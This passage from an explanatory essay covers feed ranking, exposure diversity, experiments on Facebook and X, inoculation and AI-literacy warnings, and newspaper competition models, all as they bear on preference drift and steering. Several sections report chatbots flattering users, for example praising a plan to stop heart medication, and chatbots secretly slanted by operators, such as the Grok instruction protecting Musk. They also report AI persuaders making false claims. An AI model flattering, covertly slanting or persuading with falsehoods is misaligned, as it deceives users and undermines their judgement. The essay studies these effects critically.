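The protective methods can be misused in the same way. An operator who wants users to like B could set the reference at 0.90, call it the natural level, and describe the penalty as a safeguard against drift. The operator could also word the questions about meta-preferences so that most people endorse the change. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns that a chatbot that learns each user's wishes in detail could gradually move those wishes in "commercially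 or politically valuable directions" and then appear to be doing only what the user asked. The paper calls this "preference laundering".

In each case the engineers would be using a recognised method for preventing drift. The penalty code would be the same whether the reference was 0.50 or 0.90, so an outsider would have to ask where the number came from.

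## Does more varied content protect people?

Penalizing drift requires someone to choose a reference point to measure it against. Varying what people see also requires a judgment, because even if a company only wants to stop one source, topic or opinion from filling the screen, it has to decide what counts as variety. A large test of this approach on Facebook in 2020 found no measurable effect on users' political attitudes.

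### Varied in what way?

Exposure diversity is variety in the sources, topics and viewpoints that people see. It differs from variety of supply, since a country can have hundreds of newspapers while each reader sees one. Helberger, Karppinen and D'Acunto (2018), in *Exposure diversity as a design principle for recommender systems*, found no accepted definition and argue that the right measure depends on the purpose of the variety. If the purpose is individual choice, a company might measure how satisfied users are and how often they adjust their recommendations. If it is public debate, the company might measure how often people engage with opposing political views. If the purpose is adversarial, a feed should promote minority voices and challenge dominant opinions, even if the result is less balanced.

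Engineers can build variety into a ranking in several ways. One is a diversity term, which lowers an item's score if it resembles items already on the screen:

$$\text{score}(i) = p_i - \lambda \, \max_{j \in S} \text{sim}(i, j)$$

Here $p_i$ is the chance that the user clicks item $i$, $S$ is the set of items already chosen, $\text{sim}$ measures similarity from 0 to 1, and $\lambda$ is the weight on variety. As an invented example, suppose a clip of people arguing takes first place and $\lambda$ is 0.1. A second such clip has a click chance of 0.61 and a similarity of 0.9 to the first, so it scores 0.52. A documentary has a click chance of 0.55 and a similarity of 0.1, so it scores 0.54 and takes second place. But if the user grows fonder of arguments and her click chance for the second clip rises to 0.90, that clip scores 0.81 and takes second place instead. As tastes shift, a diversity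 term with a fixed weight can become too weak to keep the ranking varied.

A stricter approach is a quota, which might allow at most one post in three from any one source or type, however much the user likes it.

Ranking across divides rewards posts that opposed groups both like. If 80% of a platform's users lean left, a partisan post that pleases 90% of them and 10% of everyone else has 74% approval overall. A post that pleases 60% of each group would lose to it on overall approval, but would win by 60% to 10% if the platform ranked each post by the lower of its two groups' approval rates. X's Community Notes, the corrections that readers write for posts, work on a similar principle. A note appears publicly only if enough people who have tended to disagree in past ratings find it helpful. Ranking this way suits public debate but works against the adversarial aim, because a minority's complaint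 that annoys most people on both sides would rank near the bottom.

Companies already have a commercial reason to add some variety. Helberger and colleagues cite research showing that recommendations closely matched to past interests can become repetitive and bore people. A company that adds variety for this reason will add enough to keep people using the service, which may not be enough to protect their tastes.

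### Interrupting the loop

Repetition increases drift. When item B in the click example starts at a click rate of 0.62 and gains 0.10 with each showing, even a short-sighted system ends up showing only B. More varied content puts other items between the showings of B.

How much this helps depends on whether tastes fade. If they never do, a quota only delays the outcome, because each showing of B still adds 0.10. Suppose instead that B's click rate falls by 0.05, back towards where it began, on every visit that shows something else. If B appears on a share $q$ of visits, its click rate changes on average by

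$$0.10q - 0.05(1 - q) = 0.15q - 0.05$$

per visit. This is zero when $q$ is one third. With B on one visit in three, its click rate goes from 0.62 to 0.72 and is back at 0.62 before B next appears. With B on every other visit, it gains 0.05 every two visits and climbs to the limit, only more slowly. A quota can therefore stop drift if it is strict enough, but setting it requires knowing how quickly a taste forms and fades.

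Some effects of a feed hardly fade. In the X experiment, people who had switched to the algorithm went on following the activist accounts it had shown them. Gauthier and his co-authors estimate that the share of posts from conservative accounts was 60% higher in these people's chronological feeds than in the feeds of people who had never switched. More varied posts added later would have to compete with posts from the accounts people already follow.

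### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

During the 2020 US election, academics worked with Meta to change the feeds of consenting users for three months. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) came closest to testing exposure diversity in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*. They randomly chose half of 23,377 Facebook users and moved posts from friends, pages and groups that shared each user's politics lower in that user's feed. In a parallel experiment, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) replaced the feed's ranking with reverse chronological order, as reported in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*.

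The table shows how each change altered the mix of sources on Facebook. The figures for chronological order come from Tech Policy Press' *A primer on the Meta 2020 US election research studies*, except the last, which is the remainder.

| Share of what users saw | Ordinary algorithm | Fewer like-minded sources | Chronological order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources that shared their politics | 53.7% | 36.2% | 48.1% |
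| Sources on the other side | 20.7% | 27.9% | 18.7% |
| Neither | 25.6% | 35.9% | 33.2% |

Ranking like-minded sources lower mostly made room for sources with no clear leaning. Ordering feeds chronologically made them less partisan but showed people even less from the other side, and it raised the share of content from untrustworthy sources by more than two thirds. That should probably worry people who propose chronological feeds as a remedy for narrowness.

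Neither change had much effect on people's political attitudes or beliefs. Nyhan and colleagues found no significant difference on any of eight preregistered measures, including hostility towards the other party, extremity of views and belief in false claims. They could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. They also tested 272 combinations of outcome and subgroup and found no significant effects. Guess and colleagues found no significant change in polarization either. A third experiment removed most reshared posts. According to CITAP's *The 2020 election on Facebook*, this reduced the political news people saw and left them knowing less about the news, but it did not significantly change their attitudes.

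These results concern opinions and feelings. The closest evidence on preferences is how users engaged with posts in Nyhan and colleagues' experiment. After weeks of seeing less from their own side, users were slightly more likely to react to, comment on or share each like-minded post they did see. This may be because the ranking left only the most appealing of those posts near the top. Still, there is no sign that a more varied feed weakened the appetite for agreeable content.

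The change did not significantly reduce time spent on Facebook, which weakens the commercial argument against trying it.

### Hostile posts on X

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) reordered posts by their content instead of their source. In the summer of 2024, 1,256 American X users installed a browser extension that reordered their feeds as they scrolled. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, such as support for partisan violence or opposition to bipartisan cooperation, and flagged any post that expressed at least four. Flagged posts made up about a tenth of what participants normally saw.

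After three days without changes, the extension spent a week pushing flagged posts down some people's feeds and adding more of them to others'. Matching control groups kept their usual feeds. The day after that week ended, people who had seen fewer hostile posts felt warmer towards the other party by 2.11 points on a 100-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06), and people who had seen more felt colder by 2.48 points (0.17 to 4.79). In surveys placed in the feed, the first group also reported less anger and sadness and the second group more, by around four or five points, but these differences had disappeared by the final survey.

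Piccardi and colleagues equate the shifts in warmth with about three years' growth in hostility between American parties. That comparison makes a two-point shift sound large, and both confidence intervals come close to zero. But reversing the treatment also reversed the effect, which is some reassurance that the effect is real.

The Facebook result may have differed because moving like-minded sources down reduced uncivil posts only from 3.15% to 2.81% of what people saw, whereas Piccardi and colleagues removed about nine tenths of the hostile posts. If hostile content makes people dislike the other side, changing the mix of sources will do little unless it also removes that content. The change that worked was closer to filtering than to adding variety. Piccardi and colleagues also mention earlier experiments in which showing people more from the other party reduced polarization in one case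 and increased it in another.

### Small effects, short studies

The X experiment on switching on the whole algorithm found similarly modest effects, though on different outcomes. Its 4,965 users stayed on their assigned feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Moving to the algorithm shifted opinions on policy priorities by 0.11 standard deviations, on the investigations of Donald Trump by 0.08 and on the war in Ukraine by 0.12. It did not change hostility between parties. These results come from about 1,200 people who had been using the chronological feed by choice, and they may respond differently from other users.

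Sceptics can conclude from this that feeds have little effect on people's politics. Nyhan and colleagues suggest three reasons: political posts were only 6.9% of what the median Facebook user saw, people also learn about politics from friends and television, and it is difficult to persuade anyone during a heated election. They think that what people see on social media may reflect their identity more than it shapes their opinions.

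One good reply is that all the participants had used the platform before the experiment, many of them for years, so an effect might already have happened. In an interview reported in Stars and Stripes (2023), Frances Haugen, the former Facebook product manager who leaked internal documents, argued that thousands of users had joined huge groups before the test of the chronological feed began. The X result supports her, since switching that algorithm on changed opinions but switching it off did not. However, Nyhan and colleagues found no sign that results differed by how long people had been on Facebook.

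Philine Widmer, a co-author of the X study, concedes in PsyPost's *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right* that its effects are small by the usual conventions, but points out that they took only seven weeks to appear, while people have used such feeds for years. The effect can't keep growing at that rate, though. If opinions kept moving by 0.12 standard deviations every seven weeks, they would move by about 0.9 in a year, and within three years the average user would be further right than nearly everyone had been at the start. That hasn't happened, so the effect must level off at some point, but a seven-week study can't show how much more it would grow first.

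There is also a kind of change that experiments on individuals will always miss. Suppose feeds affect a person directly by an amount $d$, and also affect everybody by an amount $g$, because politicians learn what spreads and friends repeat what they have read. Then the experiment measures

$$(g + d) - g = d$$

and $g$ cancels out, however large it is. Randomising whole towns or countries would help, but platforms rarely allow it, and people in one town read posts from another.

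The comparison group can change too. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, a letter responding to Guess and colleagues, shows that Facebook's temporary emergency changes to its algorithm around the 2020 election reduced misinformation in the control group's feeds. Readers could easily have mistaken those feeds for Facebook's normal ones.

The evidence is fairly strong that giving established users a broader mix of sources for three months does not change their politics. It is much weaker on whether a varied feed from the first day would prevent drift, and the null results don't answer that question. Nyhan and colleagues call for longer experiments and for experiments on new users.

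### A chatbot that gives one answer

A feed can put two opposing articles next to each other, but a chatbot usually gives one answer. Variety could mean that a single answer sets out several views, or that the chatbot gives different answers in different conversations. Suppose 60% of a country supports a policy and 40% opposes it. A chatbot that argued for the policy in 60% of conversations and against it in the rest would match public opinion, but a user who asked once would hear only one side.

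Sycophancy has the same flaw in a worse form. A flattering chatbot gives supporters of a policy arguments for it and opponents arguments against it. It would score as very diverse on a measure that pooled all its conversations, even though each user hears only her own opinion.

A useful test therefore has to examine conversations one at a time. A tester could put the same question to the chatbot repeatedly, posing as people with different opinions, and count how many of the main positions each answer describes fairly. When The New York Times questioned Grok, it measured only which way the answers leaned. An answer can lean neither way and still cover no range of views, as Grok's did when it declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent.

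More varied content is not always better. A man who wants to stop taking his heart medication needs to hear that this is dangerous, and a chatbot that presented the case for each option equally well would fail him.

Ranking across divides might suit chatbots better than quotas do. A developer could reward an answer on a political question only if raters from both sides approve of it. Training would then reward political flattery less. This approach would not have stopped GPT-4o from praising the soggy cereal cafe, because people on the left and right may enjoy that sort of compliment equally.

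### The operator picks the pool

An operator who wants to steer people can do so while satisfying most diversity rules. For example, if a regulator requires half of all political posts to come from each side, the operator can still choose the most persuasive posts from the side it favours and the clumsiest from the other.

X's feed shows that counting opposing views can be misleading. In 2023 conservative posts made up 9.3% of the political content that the algorithm showed Democrats, compared with 5.4% in their chronological feeds, so by that measure the algorithm had made their feeds more diverse. The algorithm also showed everyone 58% fewer posts from news organisations, and opinions moved to the right, apparently mostly among Republicans and Independents. None of this proves that anyone at X wanted the result. Gauthier and his co-authors cite research finding that Twitter's algorithm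 already favoured right-wing content in 2016, long before Musk bought the company. But an operator who did want that result could have pointed to the Democrats' feeds as evidence of balance.

The tools can also work in either direction. Half of Piccardi and colleagues' study was, in effect, a small test of deliberate steering, done with participants' consent. The extension added an average of about 11 hostile posts a day, chosen to agree with the user's politics, and people came to feel colder towards their opponents. Across the whole study, 74% of participants said they had not noticed the extension affecting their experience.

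*Recommenders with a mission*, a 2020 paper on measuring diversity in news, leaves the definition of diversity to media companies, which should base it on their own idea of their democratic role. That is reasonable for a newspaper with a public mission, but it gives no protection against an owner with a political agenda. Governments could choose the definition instead, and European law has let them require electronic programme guides, the on-screen menus of television channels, to give prominence to public service broadcasters. But a government can also steer what people see. Helberger and colleagues report that the House of Lords, the upper chamber of the British Parliament, wanted policy to address only the variety of content on offer, not what people consume.

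They also suggest where a push towards variety becomes manipulation. A tool that tells readers how politically balanced their reading has been prompts them to reflect, whereas one that changes their choices without their knowledge manipulates them, even for a good purpose. An operator that publishes its diversity rule is less likely to be manipulating readers than one that applies it silently, although the published rule does not show how the operator picks the posts.

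A biased chatbot can undo the benefit of even a balanced feed. Suppose someone reads three good articles for rent control and three against, then asks the platform's chatbot which side has the better evidence. If the operator has told the chatbot to favour landlords, it can call the articles against rent control well researched and add caveats to the others. The chatbots that sold sponsored e-books used a similar tactic on rival titles. One company already controls both the feed and the chatbot on X, where Grok answers users' questions.

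### When independent sources still help

Independent sources help most when people reach them without going through the operator's ranking. Following a newspaper on X is a weak safeguard if the algorithm demotes news organisations, but people can still read a newsletter or the paper's own website, or listen to a radio bulletin. This may be one reason the Facebook experiments found so little effect, since Facebook was only a small part of what most participants read and heard. It is a separate question whether competition among platforms and chatbots can give people the same protection.

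Users may also be able to reorder their feeds themselves. EurekAlert!, a science news service, points out that Piccardi and colleagues' extension worked without X's permission. A similar tool could apply a ranking chosen by the user or a trusted organisation, though it could only rearrange posts it could access.

A newspaper can correct a chatbot that misstates a candidate's record, but it can't do the same for a feed that has made a woman prefer arguments to documentaries, because the feed has not necessarily told her anything false. She would need more varied viewing, and she would have to want it. In the Facebook experiment, people who saw more from the other side reacted to each of those posts slightly less often than the control group did.

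## Can people learn to resist both kinds of influence?

Lessons and warnings are aimed at the user instead of the system, to help her notice and resist influence whatever a company shows her. Recent experiments suggest that they can work against a chatbot that argues with people. They have worked less well when the influence is hard to notice, as drift usually is.

### How inoculation works

Inoculation teaches people to recognise a manipulation technique before they meet it. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) traces the idea to William McGuire, who in 1961 compared it to vaccination. A lesson begins by warning the learner that someone may try to manipulate her, which is supposed to make her want to defend herself. It then explains why the technique is misleading and shows her a weak, harmless example. When someone later uses the technique on her, she should already have an answer.

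Early lessons prepared people for one particular argument. Newer ones teach people to recognize manipulation techniques that appear in many arguments, so the teacher doesn't have to predict which false claims they will meet. Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022), in *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, tested five 90-second videos on emotional language, incoherent arguments, false dichotomies, scapegoating and personal attacks. A headline claiming that a country must either improve its schools or deal with street crime is a false dichotomy, because it presents two options as if they were the only ones.

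In five experiments, 5,416 Americans watched either a video about a manipulation technique or a neutral one, and then rated ten invented posts, some of which used the technique. The videos improved people's ability to recognise the technique by 0.28 to 0.68 standard deviations. They improved people's judgement of which posts to trust (0.10 to 0.32) and which to share (0.10 to 0.22) by less, and some of these smaller effects were not significant. When the team repeated the test of the emotional language video a year later, the effects were larger.

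The researchers also ran two of the videos as advertisements on YouTube, where about 967,000 people watched one of them. Within a day, some of these viewers were shown a headline and asked to name the technique it used. They did better than people who had not seen a video, but the effect was tiny, with a Cohen's *h* of 0.09, just below the 0.10 that the researchers had set in advance as the smallest effect worth caring about. If about half of people would have answered correctly anyway, that is an improvement of four or five percentage points.

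One criticism of inoculation is that it may make people suspicious of everything. Let $M$ be the share of manipulative posts that a reader flags as manipulative and $N$ the share of honest posts that she flags by mistake. Her discernment is

$$D = M - N$$

Suppose she starts with $M$ at 60% and $N$ at 20%, so that $D$ is 40 points. If a lesson raises $M$ to 75% and $N$ to 35%, $D$ is still 40 points. She has only become more distrustful, though the rise in $M$ alone would look like a success. *Gamified inoculation interventions do not improve discrimination between true and fake news* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) reanalysed five earlier studies and found roughly this pattern, with players becoming readier to call any headline fake, including true ones. One of the games in those studies was Bad News, in which players take the part of someone who makes misinformation.

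The criticism is weaker against the videos, because Roozenbeek and colleagues found that the gap between manipulative and neutral posts grew. It remains unclear how much people use the skill unprompted. Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025), in *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*, point out that most tests ask people directly whether a post uses a technique, whereas someone scrolling through a feed has to notice it without being asked. Their own results in a feed were disappointing. McPhedran, Ratajczak and colleagues (2023), in *Psychological inoculation protects against the social media infodemic*, reported more encouraging results from a British experiment with 2,430 people. On a simulated platform, inoculation reduced engagement with misinformation more than labelling posts as false did.

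The protection also fades. In *Long-term effectiveness of inoculation against misinformation* (2021), Maertens and colleagues found that the effect of Bad News lasted at least three months in players they tested regularly, but was no longer significant after two months in players they did not test in between. The regular tests probably worked as reminders.

### Persuasion without tricks

The videos teach people to notice emotional language and scapegoating, but a chatbot can be very persuasive without either. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with increasingly skilled people on British policy questions. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation with a persuader. The researchers measured each effect against a chat about a neutral topic.

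| Persuader | Average shift in opinion |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 points |
| AI systems (first two experiments) | 13.9 points |

The debaters included four world champions, who had chosen the topics and had about eight paid hours to prepare. Forty-three of the debaters practised against the AI and studied its replies to their own past conversations, but this did not significantly improve their results.

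The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it made about 12 claims and did no better than the coached debaters. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) summarises an earlier study by Hackenburg and others, which likewise found that filling messages with facts mattered more than tailoring them to the individual.

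This is a problem for inoculation, because a long list of facts is not a recognisable trick, and good teachers provide one too. The claims were often false, and people could hardly tell. The share of false claims in a conversation barely correlated (0.05) with people's sense that their partner had made things up, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones. People could check the claims, but at two minutes each, checking 37 claims from a 14-minute conversation would take 74 minutes.

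Most of the effect fades. When the researchers contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect among those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. One conversation therefore has little lasting effect, but someone who talks to the same slanted chatbot every day is influenced again each time, and nobody has measured the cumulative effect. These figures also concern opinions, not preferences.

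### A warning that worked

A warning is only the first step of an inoculation lesson. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) ran two experiments with 3,208 Americans. They told some participants that language models can have motives beyond giving accurate information, that people can prompt them to persuade, and that they may emphasise one side of an issue. All participants then talked to a chatbot instructed to change their minds about a political question. The chatbot usually argued against their initial position.

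Overall, the warning cut the shift in opinion by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%). A more specific warning that also revealed the chatbot's side did no better. In the British experiment on disclosure, a label that only identified the chatbot as an AI had no effect, while quoting its instructions roughly halved its influence. Together, the two studies suggest that people need to know the chatbot may have been set up to persuade them, and that knowing its exact instructions matters less.

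Orchinik and Rand also tested whether the warnings made people distrust AI in general. Trust in generative AI fell by 0.83 points out of 100 among people who saw a warning, a drop that was not statistically significant. But every chatbot in the study was trying to persuade, so the study can't show whether warned people would also have resisted a balanced answer. The paper has not yet been peer reviewed, and the effect of the general warning narrowly missed statistical significance when the second experiment was analyzed alone. Participants read the warning just before the conversation, so the study does not show how long the protection lasts.

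If the warning had also halved the effect of the AI systems in the British persuasion experiments, it would still have been about 7 points, down from 13.9. Professional canvassers achieved that with people who hadn't been warned about them.

### A warning that failed

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 people wrote a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that the researchers configured to favour one answer, and it changed both what they wrote and the opinions they reported afterwards.

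Some of the same researchers later tested warnings in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, *Science Advances*, March 2026). Dolan (2026) describes the two experiments in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools, and some of them saw suggested phrases in favour of it that they could accept with a keypress. The opinions of those shown suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the assistant's on a five-point scale than those of people who wrote unaided. About 30% of those shown suggestions accepted none, yet their opinions moved too. Reading the same arguments as a list before writing had a weaker effect.

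In the second experiment, researchers asked 1,097 people for their opinions on subjects such as the death penalty and fracking, weeks before the writing task. They warned some participants about the assistant's bias beforehand and told others right after the task. Neither approach reduced the shift in opinions. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, about three quarters of the people who received suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced".

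A warning may have worked against the chatbot but not the writing assistant because the chatbot argued openly, usually against participants' own views, and they could argue back. The writing assistant had no visible position and offered the next few words of sentences that participants had begun. Williams-Ceci and colleagues can't say exactly how the opinions changed. People may have adjusted their views to fit what they had written, inferred their views from it, or had the assistant's arguments fresher in mind. The first two explanations do not easily account for the people who rejected every suggestion. The two studies also used different warnings and tasks, so the comparison is only suggestive.

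The researchers deliberately wrote the bias into the assistant, but it would have looked the same to participants if the model had picked it up in training without anyone wanting it. The discouraging result is therefore the best available evidence on how well a warning works against influence that has no visible persuader.

### Errors that nobody meant

Warnings did somewhat better in three experiments reported in *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026). Participants played doctors and diagnosed an invented disease by judging whether pictures of tissue samples showed more dark or light cells. An AI system gave advice that was wrong in a consistent direction. After 60 samples the advice stopped, and participants judged another 25 alone to show whether they had picked up the system's bias.

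People told that the system was wrong 20% of the time followed fewer bad recommendations and picked up less bias than people told that it was right 80% of the time. A general warning about errors and bias also helped. Still, in the third experiment, people who were warned and used the AI made more mistakes than people who had no AI.

This is closer to drift than a chatbot with a hidden political instruction is, because a system can be wrong in a consistent direction without anyone intending it. But participants could see the right answer by looking at the cells, while a person whose feed is changing her tastes has nothing comparable to check them against.

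### Does it help to know how chatbots work?

A column in The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, discusses the objection that the people in the writing experiments may not have understood the technology well enough. If so, AI literacy, the knowledge and skills people need to use AI systems sensibly, might work where a single warning fails.

*Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tests a 15-minute tutorial in which people play the part of a language model in training. They predict the next word, imitate model answers, and then choose between answers according to a reward. They also write persuasive messages about losing weight and see how a model can use emotional appeals. A control group watched a video on the history of AI. Each participant then talked to one of three chatbots. One asked for a charity donation, one tried to extract money for no stated purpose, and one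 recommended hotels while favouring some of them.

Among the 274 participants, those who had taken the tutorial had 42% lower odds of complying with the chatbot. For example, if half of the control group complied, about 37% of the tutorial group would have. The interval around the estimate was wide and only just excluded no effect. No real money changed hands, although participants were told to behave as if it did.

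The tutorial raised people's scores on an AI literacy questionnaire, but those scores did not predict who resisted, so the result only weakly supports the idea that knowledge protects people. The tutorial may have worked as a long warning, since it showed people how models persuade shortly before a model tried to persuade them.

Compliance also fell with the charity and the hotels, so people may have learned to resist legitimate persuasion too, which Fan and colleagues acknowledge as a possible limitation. There are hints, though, that the tutorial made people more discerning. Among those who paid, people who had taken the tutorial gave more on average to the charity than the control group did (about $72 against $63) and less to the chatbot with no cause ($43 against $61). These averages come from small groups, and the differences could easily be due to chance.

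Nobody seems to have tested whether AI literacy lessons make people rely less on flattering answers. The closest evidence is an experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, in which warnings lowered people's trust in a flattering chatbot but did not significantly reduce its influence. Knowing that a model learned to please its raters might help people discount its praise, but they would have to doubt the chatbot just when it was agreeing with them.

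The law also does little to spread such knowledge among the public. Article 4 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires companies that provide AI systems or use them professionally to take measures to ensure that their staff, and others who operate the systems on their behalf, are sufficiently AI literate. The Act's definition of AI literacy also mentions people whom AI systems affect, but the duty does not extend to them. A bank has to train the employee who runs its chatbot, but no one has to teach the customer, or a voter who talks to a slanted chatbot at home.

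### Nothing to recognise, nobody to resist

Inoculation suits deliberate steering better than drift because it warns people about an opponent and shows them an example of what the opponent does. When an operator has told its chatbot to favour a political party, someone is trying to change the user's mind, and a user who hears about it can become annoyed and argue back.

The company did not set out to change the woman whose taste moved from documentaries to arguments, and no single clip needs to contain a trick. Teaching her how autoplay and endless scrolling keep people watching might help her stop sooner, but it would not show her which way the ranking was moving her tastes. She also has little reason to feel threatened, because the feed gives her what she now enjoys.

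A system can change people's judgements without arguing. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* describes an experiment in which people judged whether groups of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw a biased algorithm's answer. When it disagreed with them, they changed their answer about a third of the time. After 300 rounds, their own judgements had become more biased. The algorithm gave no reasons, so learning to spot rhetorical tricks would not have helped them resist it. The experiment tested judgements, not preferences, but a feed could plausibly shift tastes through repetition in much the same way.

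Inoculation could still help against drift if a feed learns to favour manipulative content. Twitter's algorithm in 2023 showed people angrier posts than they would otherwise have seen, and someone trained to notice emotional language might have given those posts less attention. That would also have changed the clicks the algorithm learned from. But the training would not protect her from a gradual change in her interests that involved no manipulative posts.

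### Second sources and written records

The user habit most likely to work against both kinds of influence is checking with someone or something outside the system, but the right source depends on the problem. If an operator has slanted one chatbot, a chatbot from another company may well reveal the slant. This works poorly against flattery, because other companies' chatbots tend to flatter too. If a man tells two chatbots that he plans to stop taking his heart medication, both may praise the plan. He would do better to ask his pharmacist, or to ask the chatbot a neutral question, such as what happens to people who stop taking the drug, without mentioning his plan.

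A second source is little help against a change in taste. Another service can offer the woman more documentaries, but she won't learn from it that she used to prefer them. For that she needs a record of what she wanted earlier. Mor Naaman, who worked on both writing studies, told Science News that he turns to AI only after writing down his own thoughts, so that he knows the idea started with him. Something similar might work for a feed. If she wrote down every few months what she would like to watch more of, she could compare the notes and see how her tastes had changed.

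Such a record would also help against steering, because a voter could see that her view of rent control had moved since she began talking to a particular chatbot. Nobody seems to have tested this habit properly. People in the second writing experiment had recorded their opinions weeks earlier and still shifted, but the habit depends on rereading what one wrote, which was not part of the experiment. Few people would keep such notes for two years. And a woman who discovers that she used to love documentaries may decide, like Bob after his conversion, that her old preference was a mistake.

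## Does competition restrain or worsen the problem?

Checking one chatbot against another relies on competition, because it helps only if the second chatbot's maker has no reason to share the first one's slant. Competition might also protect people who never check, if companies fear losing customers to a more honest rival, but customers can also leave for a more flattering one. Economists studied this problem in newspapers about two decades ago and found that the effect of competition depends largely on whether the slant comes from the owner or the readers.

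### Slant that owners want

Rivals make it harder for an owner, or someone who can pay or threaten owners, to keep a story hidden. Gentzkow and Shapiro (2008), in *Competition and Truth in the Market for News*, explain one reason with a model by the economists Besley and Prat, in which a government bribes newspapers to suppress a damaging story. Let $N$ be the number of papers that have the story, $R$ the revenue a paper would earn by printing it alone, and $V$ the value of silence to the government. Any paper could refuse the bribe and earn $R$, so the government has to pay each of them at least that much. Suppression is worthwhile only if

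$$V \geq N R$$

If a story is worth $10 million to each newspaper and silence is worth $35 million to the government, the government can afford to bribe three papers but not four. Competition among chatbots would likewise make it more expensive for a government or large advertiser to get all of them to leave something out. But Gentzkow and Shapiro note that a government may threaten firms instead of paying them. A threat that works never has to be carried out, so silencing many firms this way can cost the government no more than silencing one.

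Rivals can also discipline an owner who slants the news for political reasons. In the 1870s American newspapers reported that a company called Crédit Mobilier had bribed congressmen, most of them Republicans. Republican papers at first dismissed the story as lies, but they eventually printed as many of the key facts as Democratic papers did, so even people who read only Republican papers learned them. Gentzkow and Shapiro think the editors knew that some of their readers would learn the truth elsewhere and stop trusting them.

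Two newspapers can discipline each other in this way without competing for customers, as long as they cover the same events and some of one paper's readers hear what the other reports. The Boston Globe and the Los Angeles Times sell to different cities, but a scoop in one can embarrass the other. This is encouraging for chatbots, because a newspaper that tests a chatbot's answers can expose a slant even if hardly anyone switches. Something similar happened with Grok in February 2025, when xAI removed the instruction protecting Musk after users found it.

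Exposure restrains a firm only if it values a reputation for accuracy. Gentzkow and Shapiro also report that who owned an American newspaper had no detectable effect on its slant, which suggests that owners mostly printed what local readers wanted. This may well not hold for a chatbot whose owner publicly promises to change its answers.

### Slant that customers want

Mullainathan and Shleifer (2005), in *The Market for News*, leave owners' politics out and assume that readers enjoy news that fits their beliefs. Let $d$ be the facts a newspaper receives, $s$ the slant it adds, and $n = d + s$ the news it prints. A reader who believes $b$ and pays a price $P$ gets

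$$U = \bar u - \chi s^2 - \phi (n - b)^2 - P$$

Here $\bar u$ is the basic value of reading the news, $\chi$ measures how much she dislikes slant as such, and $\phi$ how much she dislikes having her beliefs contradicted. The news she likes best is a weighted average of her belief and the facts:

$$n = \frac{\phi}{\chi + \phi}\, b + \frac{\chi}{\chi + \phi}\, d$$

Suppose readers value accuracy and agreement with their beliefs equally, and all of them believe the economy is growing (1) when it is flat (0). A single newspaper will report 0.5. If a second paper enters the market, it will also report 0.5, because readers would like any other report less. Competition therefore lowers the price without changing the slant.

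If readers' beliefs are spread evenly from −1 to 1, a single newspaper takes position 0, while two competing newspapers take −0.75 and 0.75. Even the most optimistic reader would prefer 0.5, so both newspapers are more extreme than any of their readers want. Moving apart lets both charge more, because readers are less likely to switch to a very different newspaper to save a little money.

The exception is a reader who buys both newspapers. In this model newspapers slant by leaving facts out, so if one omits the good news and the other omits the bad, a reader of both gets all the facts. Mullainathan and Shleifer conclude that differences among readers matter more for accuracy than competition itself.

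Rivals may still help, depending on why readers like agreeable news. Gentzkow and Shapiro distinguish people who knowingly choose it, as fans of a partisan radio host do, from people who think it is more accurate. If a rival exposes what their source leaves out, the fans will not mind because they did not expect balance, but readers who wanted accuracy will be annoyed and may leave. A flattering chatbot probably has users of both kinds, and only those who mistake its praise for good judgement would leave if they learned it was flattery.

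### Feeds and chatbots are not newspapers

Slant that owners want closely resembles deliberate steering. Slant that customers want resembles preference drift less closely, because the reader's belief $b$ is fixed in the 2005 model, whereas drift changes what she wants.

*Media Bias* (Mullainathan and Shleifer, 2002) separates ideology, which comes from owners or journalists who want to move opinion, from spin, which comes from the need to tell a memorable story. If readers weigh evidence rationally, competition cancels the effect of ideology. But if readers sort news into simple categories and forget what does not fit, competition makes spin worse, because each outlet's version strengthens the category that later outlets have to match. An ideological outlet that reports a story first can then set its slant, and later outlets will reinforce it even if they have no ideology of their own.

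Switching to a competing feed may not undo a change in a user's tastes, because the new feed can reinforce it. Suppose that in the click example a feed that plans ahead shows the user B twice, and she then moves to a rival that considers only the next click. The rival keeps showing her B because she now clicks it at a rate of 0.70, against 0.60 for A. If she had started with the rival, it would have shown her A.

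Switching also costs more than buying a different newspaper. Someone who leaves a social network loses contact with friends there, and someone who leaves a chatbot may lose its record of past conversations. Suppose both services are free, a rival offers exactly the news a user likes best, and moving costs her $c$. In the 2005 model, an owner can then print news that is a distance $x$ from her favourite without losing her, as long as

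$$(\chi + \phi)\, x^2 \leq c$$

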